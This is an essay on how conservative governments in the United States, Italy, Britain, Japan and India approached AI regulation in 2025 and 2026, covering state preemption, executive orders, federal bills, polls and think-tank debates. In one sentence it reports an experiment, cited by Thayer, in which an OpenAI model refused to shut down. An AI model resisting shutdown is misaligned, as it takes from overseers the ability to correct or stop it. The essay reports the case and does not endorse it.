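Republicans have held the presidency and both houses of Congress since January 2025. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The clearest AI statute Republicans have passed since then is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which Ted Cruz wrote with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

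No federal statute yet requires developers to do anything specific before training or releasing a frontier model. Much of the debate has been about whether states may impose such requirements instead.

### The 99–1 vote

The House approved a ten-year ban on state AI rules in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill, and the ban's supporters then weakened it in stages in the Senate. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how they first changed it so that only states that did not regulate AI could get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It made exceptions for child safety laws and for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without permission. Critics thought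 these exceptions would do little, because a state rule could still fail if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Blackburn backed out of the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision. On 1 July, the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

Republican senators were less united against preemption than the vote count suggests. Cruz voted to strike the provision after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, but said the deal could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the provision, opposed the entire budget bill. The governors are better evidence of conservative opposition. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in writing to Congress against the ban.

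Blackburn's reason was that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had protected children and performers. This is an objection to cancelling state laws without replacing them, so it leaves room for a federal law that provides the same protections.

### Federalism and the national market

Both sides of this dispute can claim to defend the Constitution. Its framers left most everyday lawmaking to the states but gave Congress power over trade between them, partly because the states had been taxing and obstructing one another's goods.

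The best argument for preemption is also about self-government. Because a company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, a California law on how models must be built also determines which models Texans get. California's legislators then in effect govern Texans, who never voted for them. Sam Altman made a practical version of this argument to Cruz, saying it was very hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules.

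This argument is much weaker for rules about how people use a product in one place. A company can check the ages of its users in Tennessee without changing anything for users in Ohio. States can also learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a bad national rule harms the whole country at once. A conservative who took both ideas seriously would probably divide the work much as subsidiarity does, with Congress governing the development of frontier models and the states governing most of their diffusion.

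### Trump's order of December 2025

Congress failed again to pass a moratorium that autumn. A draft executive order to preempt state AI regulation leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. At the ceremony he said there must be "a central source of approval" for developers (Hendrix, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, 2025). No federal office approved frontier models at the time, and the order did not create one.

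A president can't cancel a state law. Three days before Trump signed the order, Florida governor Ron DeSantis said that an executive order "doesn't/can't" preempt the states, although Congress theoretically could (California Insider, *Trump Signs Order to Prevent States From Regulating AI*). Trump therefore put indirect pressure on the states. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States that don't comply with the planned national framework can also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to the summary in the AGORA policy database (*Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

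Trump also asked officials to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws. The law would still let states protect children, make decisions about data centres and set rules for their own use of AI.

Two Supreme Court cases make the order awkward for conservatives. In 2023 the court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Neil Gorsuch, a conservative justice, wrote the main opinion. A task force that challenges a state AI law because of its effects in other states has to overcome that decision. In 2012 Republican state officials persuaded the court that Congress could not threaten to take existing Medicaid money away from states that refused to expand the programme. The broadband grants are far smaller, so judges might well allow the order's condition on them. But anyone who objected on principle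 in 2012 to Washington using money to make states comply should find this order hard to support.

Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more and more, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed many of the broad early bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems. Legislators then introduced narrower bills on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Oakeshott preferred remedies for specific defects to general improvements, and by that standard the narrower bills were more conservative than the broad ones.

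### Bills in Congress and the states

Republicans wrote or co-wrote most of the main proposals, and they disagree about who should have to prove what.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | Make developers of the largest models take part in federal testing before release | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
| Cruz's waiver bill | Let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
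| Blackburn's framework | Create a duty to prevent harm, protect children and performers, and override some state laws | Not passed |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Override state AI laws for three years | Released June 2026; not passed |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Florida's AI "bill of rights" | Give parents control over minors' use of companion chatbots, among other protections | Passed the state Senate in 2026 but died in the House in the regular session |
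| Utah's laws of 2024 and 2025 | Require disclosure of AI and regulate mental health chatbots | In force |
| Utah's frontier transparency bill | Make frontier developers publish safety plans | Failed in 2026 |

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the strictest of these bills with a Republican sponsor. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over information such as code and training data on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would use what they learned to recommend permanent rules, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

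A Burkean could find a lot to like in that design, since the government would study the systems before writing permanent law, and the temporary law would expire automatically. Most Republicans would be less comfortable with another provision requiring officials to prepare options for handling superintelligence, including nationalisation. In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

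Cruz's bill starts from the opposite presumption. A company could ask the White House science office to waive or change a federal rule that got in its way, for two years at a time and up to ten years in total. The company would have to describe the risks and explain how it would limit them. Burke might have approved of the caution in making waivers temporary, but the bill treats the existing rule as the obstacle. Few federal rules deal with training frontier models, so the waivers would mostly speed up the spread of AI into regulated fields such as medicine and finance.

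In December 2025, Blackburn published an outline of a framework that she named after Trump. It would override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models but give developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The framework is consistent with her opposition to the moratorium, because it would give people federal protection in place of the state laws it overrides.

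Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft bill in the House in June 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. Yingling had asked for a similar time limit in 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

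By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger deal that would override state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That would at least supply the federal rule the moratorium lacked. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar said their own talks on AI safety were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee vote could come only after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

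At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley then announced a proposal to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party. Liability is an old conservative alternative to regulation. Courts apply it case by case, it needs no new agency, and companies have to guess in advance what a jury would consider careless. It works badly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, and it cannot work if no one survives to sue.

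### Florida and Utah

Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, signed one of the first state AI laws in March 2024. Businesses must tell customers they are dealing with a machine if the customers ask, and some licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked. The law also set up an office that can relax state rules for a company while it tests a product, an idea similar to Cruz's waivers. A 2025 Utah law bars companies that run mental health chatbots from selling users' identifiable health information.

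These laws deal with diffusion. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would also have covered development, by requiring frontier companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting children. The bill failed after the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed it. Trump had promised to leave child safety to the states, but he had not promised the same for rules on frontier developers, and Fiefia's bill combined the two.

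In Florida, DeSantis proposed his AI "bill of rights" a week before Trump signed the December order. He wanted to give parents control over chatbots, protect people's names and likenesses from AI copying, and let local governments refuse data centres. Much of this fell within the areas that Trump said the states could keep. The Florida Senate passed a version, but the House, also Republican, did not take it up in the regular session. So even a popular conservative governor with large Republican majorities could not rely on his party to use the powers that federalism gives the state.

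### A letter and two orders

In a May 2026 letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The signatories included Steve Bannon and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. They compared AI with nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government strictly controls. They also wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves" (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026).

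This would place the burden of proof on companies before they release a model, but not before they train one.

Trump was about to sign a much milder order. Officials had spent weeks writing it in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company limited access to it. The order would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. On 21 May, with executives already travelling to Washington for the ceremony, Trump called off the signing and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

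Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes Trump's reversal to late calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, reportedly feared that voluntary testing would in practice become a licensing requirement, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Gregory Conti expects the opposite, that regulators will be too weak and slow to impose guardrails when they matter. Both fears are reasonable, but they support very different policies. Conservatives who use whichever one suits the case at hand aren't following a principle about regulation.

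The White House had meanwhile stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cites. He calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing and points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model almost as capable, did not get the same scrutiny. Someone who values limited government should probably dislike this more than a statute, because a company can read a statute, plan for it and challenge it in court, and its competitors must obey it too.

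Less than two weeks later, in early June, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, supported the order but asked the administration to consider the possibility that AI will improve itself without human help in any voluntary testing (Bloomberg Government, *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says*, 2026). Testing remained voluntary, so the 60 allies did not get the approval they had asked for.

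### What Republican voters tell pollsters

The day after Trump cancelled the May order, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, released a poll of Republican voters. In the poll, 79% favoured government safety testing of AI models before release, and 87% favoured letting the government block models that pose a national security threat. Kahn's report of the poll doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions.

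More people supported blocking models than testing them, even though blocking is the stronger power. This is probably because the question about blocking assumed the model was a threat. As Kahn describes them, neither question mentioned downsides such as slower progress or a smaller lead over China.

Gallup asked about that trade-off in a 2025 survey of 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China. Its interests are therefore quite different from the institute's. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules. The two polls agree, which makes it more likely that the institute's result reflects real opinion. But "rules" is vague, and the figures don't show how many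 Republicans would change their vote over AI.

### The think tanks argue it out

In the same month, the Washington Examiner began a series in which conservative think tanks argued over what the movement should believe after Trump. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, wrote about AI for the series. In August he expanded his argument into a paper, which shows what people close to the administration were willing to propose.

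Thayer (2026), in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, starts from the Declaration of Independence. He argues that government exists to secure liberty and that liberty depends on order, so the state should protect the communities in which people learn to be free: the family, the church, the neighbourhood and the nation. In his view, companies can't be trusted with this job because they answer to shareholders, and he treats the public promises of Anthropic and OpenAI as empty. He values efficiency only as a means to other ends.

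Thayer proposes age checks on chatbots and parental access to children's conversations with them. Companies would have to pay for the power grid upgrades their data centres need, which several now only promise to do. Antitrust officials would stop landlords and grocers from using shared software to raise prices. Chip firms would have to make one chip in America for every chip their customers import or else face tariffs.

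Thayer also says that AI should augment workers rather than replace them, which is Vance's standard too. His examples show how hard the standard is to apply, since a politician could use it to protect or abolish almost any job. He wants machines to take over bomb disposal and deep-sea welding, which few people would oppose. But he also includes much of the routine work of software development, and in the earlier essay, the Washington Examiner's *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026), he put coding on the same list as nuclear cleanup. Plenty of programmers support a family on that work and don't find it degrading.

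The largest gap in the paper is between Thayer's diagnosis and his remedy. He writes that AI's leaders "can't even control the monster they created" and cites an experiment in which an OpenAI model refused to shut down. But for the most capable models, he asks the government only to make sure their safeguards resist misuse and to prepare to respond to attacks. He doesn't propose a test that a model must pass before release, or any limit on building a more powerful one. He also begins by endorsing Trump's goal of global AI dominance. The Humans First letter asks for more than Thayer does, though it is much shorter.

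Other contributors to the newspaper defined conservative policy differently. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026) argues that conservatives have always passed laws to protect families, wages and national security when markets did not. David Burton of Advancing American Freedom disagreed, in a debate introduced by the Washington Examiner's *The Right Way Forward* (2026). He attacked economic nationalism and industrial policy in general as liberal policies under a conservative label. By his reasoning, Thayer's chip tariffs would be liberal policy too.

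*Why both parties must step back to let AI innovate*, a free-market essay in the Washington Examiner, calls for lower corporate taxes and warns against European-style regulation, but it accepts federal rules to protect national security, intellectual property, personal data, children and the elderly. The Heritage Foundation paper, which advised legislators not to act first, also made an exception for children. Protecting children is the one thing nearly all these writers agree on. They disagree about adults' jobs and about who, if anyone, should check a frontier model. Those are the areas where building superintelligence would put the most pressure on inherited institutions.

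### September 2026

The argument intensified when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old employee of Anthropic, quit because he thought the company was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on aligning AI with human values, agreed and put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10%, as Nicastro recounts. A few days later, Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown.

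Sacks said that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down without using Washington to slow their competitors. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, repeated this argument. He told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it didn't yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories to meet first. Mike Rogers, an ally of Trump running for the Senate in Michigan, disagreed, saying that Amodei had convinced him development must slow down so that government could catch up. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports all these replies.

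Johnson's caution about laws nobody understands is a respectable conservative position, but it is less convincing because he led the House when it voted to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. That vote was also a decision about a technology Congress didn't understand.

Trump went further than Johnson. In the posts where he called AI risk a "HOAX", he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. This made him suspicious, although it could equally suggest that the leaders were sincere. He added that China's president had just promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

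His other claim, that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs, conflicts with an older American conservatism. James Madison warned in *Federalist* No. 10 that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", and the Constitution's checks and balances guard against that possibility. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the AI systems built during it would remain, so even someone who fully trusts his judgement could not rely on it as a guardrail after that.

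More than a dozen of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress publicly disagreed with Trump, telling the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the state moratorium, said "It's not a hoax." John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about machines becoming something like an independent species that would "no longer work for us". Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view the least popular position in America. Acknowledging the risks did not commit these members to supporting a bill. The House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs but left that week for a recess of about six weeks without acting on the risks.

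On 15 September Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Both attacked the power of AI's owners, and Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie". They disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They could probably agree on a domestic law that required testing, but they would have more trouble agreeing on a slowdown, which most people expect to depend on what China does.

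The Future of Life Institute organised the event, paid for the May poll and took part in the Pope's October meeting, so the three aren't independent signs that conservatives have turned against AI.

### Guardrails without regulation

By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). His choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that he doesn't think the danger is entirely imaginary.

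In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That same day, news came that members of both parties had formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Any bill they write will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law.

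Trump's November statements are more consistent than they look. He seems willing to have the executive branch monitor AI companies, test their models by agreement and sometimes intervene, as it did with Mythos, but he doesn't want a law that binds the companies or himself. That leaves much to the discretion of whoever is president. Sacks warned in May that a later administration could turn voluntary testing into something else. Conservatives who accept Trump's discretion over AI would also have to accept it in a Democratic successor.

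## Do governments of the right outside the United States choose differently?

Unlike conservatives elsewhere, the American right governs the country where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. If conservatism itself causes the conflict between defending inherited institutions and backing frontier AI, conservatives in Italy, Britain and Japan should face it too. If hosting these companies causes it, governments with no such companies to protect should find restraint easier.

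### Italy

Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister since 2022, is close to the national-conservative movement and spoke at its conference in Rome in 2020. She invited Pope Francis to speak about AI at the G7 summit she hosted in June 2024, which made him the first pope to attend one. She still talks about AI in moral terms. At a G7 meeting in September 2026, she called for global rules, a "moral compass" and technological humanism, and said the market can't decide what is true, according to Secolo d'Italia's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech* (2026). In June 2026, she warned the Senate that democracy is at risk when people can't tell true from false. She also worried about professional workers, whom she called part of the backbone of the Italian system, according to Radiocor's news dispatch *AI*.

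Italy's parliament passed the Meloni government's AI law, Law 132, in September 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive national framework in a European Union (EU) member state. Trevisi writes in *Italian framework law on artificial intelligence* that one of the law's stated aims is technology that leaves humans in control. Employers who use AI in work processes must tell their employees and must use it in ways that respect human dignity, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025). Doctors and judges keep the final decision, and lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Anyone who harms a person by spreading a deepfake can go to prison for up to five years.

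A conservative could defend nearly all of this, because the rules protect parents' authority over their children and patients' trust in their doctors. But the rules govern diffusion. McDermott's *Italy becomes the first in Europe to set national AI rules* (2025) notes that the law adds no compliance obligations to those in the EU's AI Act. The EU act, not the Italian law, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

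Meloni's government had a chance to influence those requirements while the EU was still negotiating the act. In November 2023, Italy joined France and Germany in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. They preferred codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Italy was stricter on the use of AI than Brussels wanted. The European Commission reviewed a draft of Law 132 in 2024 and asked Italy to be more open to using AI, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

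So Italy has been fairly strict about diffusion and lenient about development, which is one way an American conservative could also resolve the contradiction. Italy gives up little by doing this. Its universities and companies have trained language models, but none close to the frontier, so the government has never had to choose between its humanism and a national champion. The government does want an AI industry, and the law allows up to €1 billion of public venture capital for AI and related technologies. It also makes the same national authorities responsible for promoting AI and supervising it.

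The law also left a lot for later decrees. In June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two of them, covering the powers of the authorities, training, police use of AI, and civil and criminal liability (Briotti, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said that AI would support the police but never replace human decisions (Sky TG24, *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA. Piantedosi*, 2026).

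### Britain

Britain's Conservative government took the danger of frontier AI seriously earlier than most. In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States and China signed its declaration. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, because he didn't think companies should be the only ones checking their own work. He declined to legislate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

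The Heritage Foundation gives American legislators similar advice about waiting, but Sunak paid for an institution that could find the answers. His approach is close to O'Hara's version of Burke, in which people evaluate each step rigorously before taking the next. Its weakness was that companies could refuse to let the institute test their models, and the institute could not stop a release.

Since losing power in July 2024, the Conservatives have focused their AI policy mostly on attracting companies. In July 2026 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned against regulating so much that AI firms never come to Britain. She wanted the country to be "great at developing AI" and added, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it" (Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*). She seems to have meant the spread of the technology, not the behaviour of the models. In the House of Commons in May 2026, Julia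 Lopez, the party's technology spokesperson, demanded a guarantee that Britain would not align with the EU's AI Act. She insisted that Brexit was not "some exercise in nostalgia" and had given Britain an advantage in the industries of the future (Parallel Parliament (2026), *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*).

Claire Coutinho, who was Sunak's energy secretary, made the fullest argument in a June 2026 speech, *Cheap Energy for AI* (Coutinho, 2026). She promised that a Conservative government would auction grid connections, let businesses build their own, and make it easier for them to generate power on site from gas or small nuclear reactors. She thinks data centres could lower household bills. Demand for electricity is falling in Britain, so fewer users share the network's fixed costs, and large new customers would take on part of them. Some American voters rejected data centres because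 they feared higher bills. She could be right where the network has spare capacity, but not where other customers have to help pay for new lines and power stations.

Coutinho appeals to inheritance when she says that at every turning point in modern history, Britain understood that growth comes from cheap energy and economic freedom. This is a British version of Barthold's claim that enterprise is the tradition. She calls her opponents "New Luddites". She accepts that people are right to worry about their jobs, but she answers that AI will happen anyway and that the only question is where it happens.

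Her party also describes AI in two conflicting ways. Badenoch compares it to the internet in the early to mid-1990s, while Coutinho says this moment will make or break the country for a century. Sunak could at least say both that the stakes were high and that little was known, because he was funding work to learn more.

Britain now has a Labour government, led by Andy Burnham after Keir Starmer's resignation in June 2026. Labour kept the institute that Sunak's government created, renaming it the AI Security Institute, and the institute's leaders have become more worried. In a letter that Burnham had the institute publish in November, they wrote that they were highly uncertain but believed AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self (2026)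 reports in *Burnham* that the prime minister told MPs the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that he would seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

Yet Labour hasn't chosen a domestic law either. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

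Britain's record is useful because the country's position stayed much the same while parties and leaders changed. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no frontier developer of its own. Sunak, Burnham and Badenoch come from two parties and disagree about how dangerous AI is, but none of them has made a binding law on frontier models a priority. Britain's dependence on foreign companies probably explains this better than conservatism does, but it can't explain why Sunak's party stopped talking about the danger after he left, while the evidence for it was growing.

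### Japan

The Liberal Democratic Party, a conservative party despite its name, has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. Its AI promotion act passed in May 2025 under Shigeru Ishiba. Sanae Takaichi, from the party's right wing, became prime minister that October and won a large majority in February 2026.

The act sets up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy but doesn't fine them if they refuse. If someone misuses AI in a way that violates people's rights, officials can investigate, advise the company and inform the public.

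The main reasons the government gave for the act were that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were anxious about it. An official survey for the 2023 financial year found that 9.1% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States. Ministers thought that criminal law and industry-specific laws already covered many of AI's harms, and that heavy new rules would discourage companies that were already slow to adopt it.

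Japanese ministries have also long guided companies through informal advice, which firms follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. A Burkean could admire a law that relies on this existing custom instead of importing a system of penalties. But the custom works best on companies that expect to operate in Japan for a long time, and the developers of frontier models are mostly American or Chinese. Japanese firms train smaller models, often specialised in the Japanese language.

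Japan had an early test of this approach in October 2025, when users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 posted many imitations of famous Japanese characters. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for AI, called anime and manga irreplaceable treasures, and the government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. They were plainly defending a national inheritance. But a copyright exception in force since 2019 usually lets developers train models on published works without permission, so Japanese law made it easier to build the systems that the minister was complaining about.

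Japan's conservatives have a better reason than most conservatives to think AI could support old institutions. The working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s, and many villages are short of nurses, drivers and shopkeepers. A machine that keeps a rural clinic open may not take anybody's job, and the village might disappear without it. But such a machine, like Boyle's tutor, doesn't require superintelligence.

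### India

India's government ties AI to national tradition more openly than Japan's does. Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party is Hindu nationalist. When his government hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it chose a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all. It had already called the seven principles in its November 2025 AI governance guidelines "sutras", after the terse sayings of classical Indian texts.

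One of the sutras is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants to hold a technology back. The government decided that India didn't need a separate AI law for now. It uses traditional vocabulary for a policy that Burke's argument would not support.

Language gives the government a more substantial link between inherited culture and AI. Models trained mostly on English text may serve speakers of India's many other languages badly, and children may drift towards whichever language works best with AI. The government pays for computing power so that Indian companies can train their own models, though none has reached the frontier. Someone who loves Tamil or Marathi has a reason to want such models, but not to rush their development.

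### Countries that build and countries that use

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) adds that the order covered Britain, Italy and Japan, and that Anthropic took both models offline altogether to ensure compliance. Fortune (2026) wrote that Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" for the first time, and that European officials renewed calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under a country's own control.

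The order shows how much a nationalist's conclusions depend on where they live. An American who wants a strong and independent nation can argue for winning the race, while an Italian who wants the same for Italy has to worry about depending on the winner, even a friendly one. Coutinho said people were right to worry about sovereignty, and she proposed making it profitable to build data centres in Britain. That would keep British health records on British soil, but it wouldn't have helped in June, because the order depended on who was using the models, not on where the computers were.

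A country in this position could try to build its own frontier models. That would cost many billions, and a conservative government that succeeded would face the same problem as the United States, because it would have a powerful domestic industry and a rival to beat. The country could instead accept its dependence, as Britain largely has. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) observes that British technology policy has put the relationship with Washington first for two decades.

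Or it could ask for international rules, as Meloni does. American national conservatives tend to distrust such rules, but a government without frontier companies can't control them through domestic law and has to work through other governments. Burnham, from the left, has reached the same conclusion. American conservatives' hostility to global agreements on AI is therefore due in good part to their country having frontier companies, and also to their older suspicion of international bodies.

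Italy has some power over the developers, but it comes from the EU. If Italy alone imposed demanding rules, a company could keep its newest model out of the country, which is what Reynolds fears for Britain. Leaving the whole European market would cost the company far more. So a national conservative who wants to restrain American AI companies gets most of her bargaining power from the kind of supranational body her movement complains about.

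Each of these governments of the right has promoted AI while honouring some inheritance, although none had a leading company to protect or a realistic chance of winning the race. America's position therefore doesn't fully explain why the right endorses AI. These governments usually feared being left behind, which a weak country can fear as much as a strong one. The contradiction between defending an inheritance and promoting AI is milder for them because they mostly endorse the spread of AI, which they can regulate or reverse, while others decide whether to build superintelligence.

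That makes their restraint hard to judge. Italy's rules on doctors, judges and children restrict Italian users, but no Italian company has lost a lead at the frontier because of them. The nearest thing to a test came in 2023, when Meloni's government could have supported binding duties for developers but asked for codes of conduct instead.
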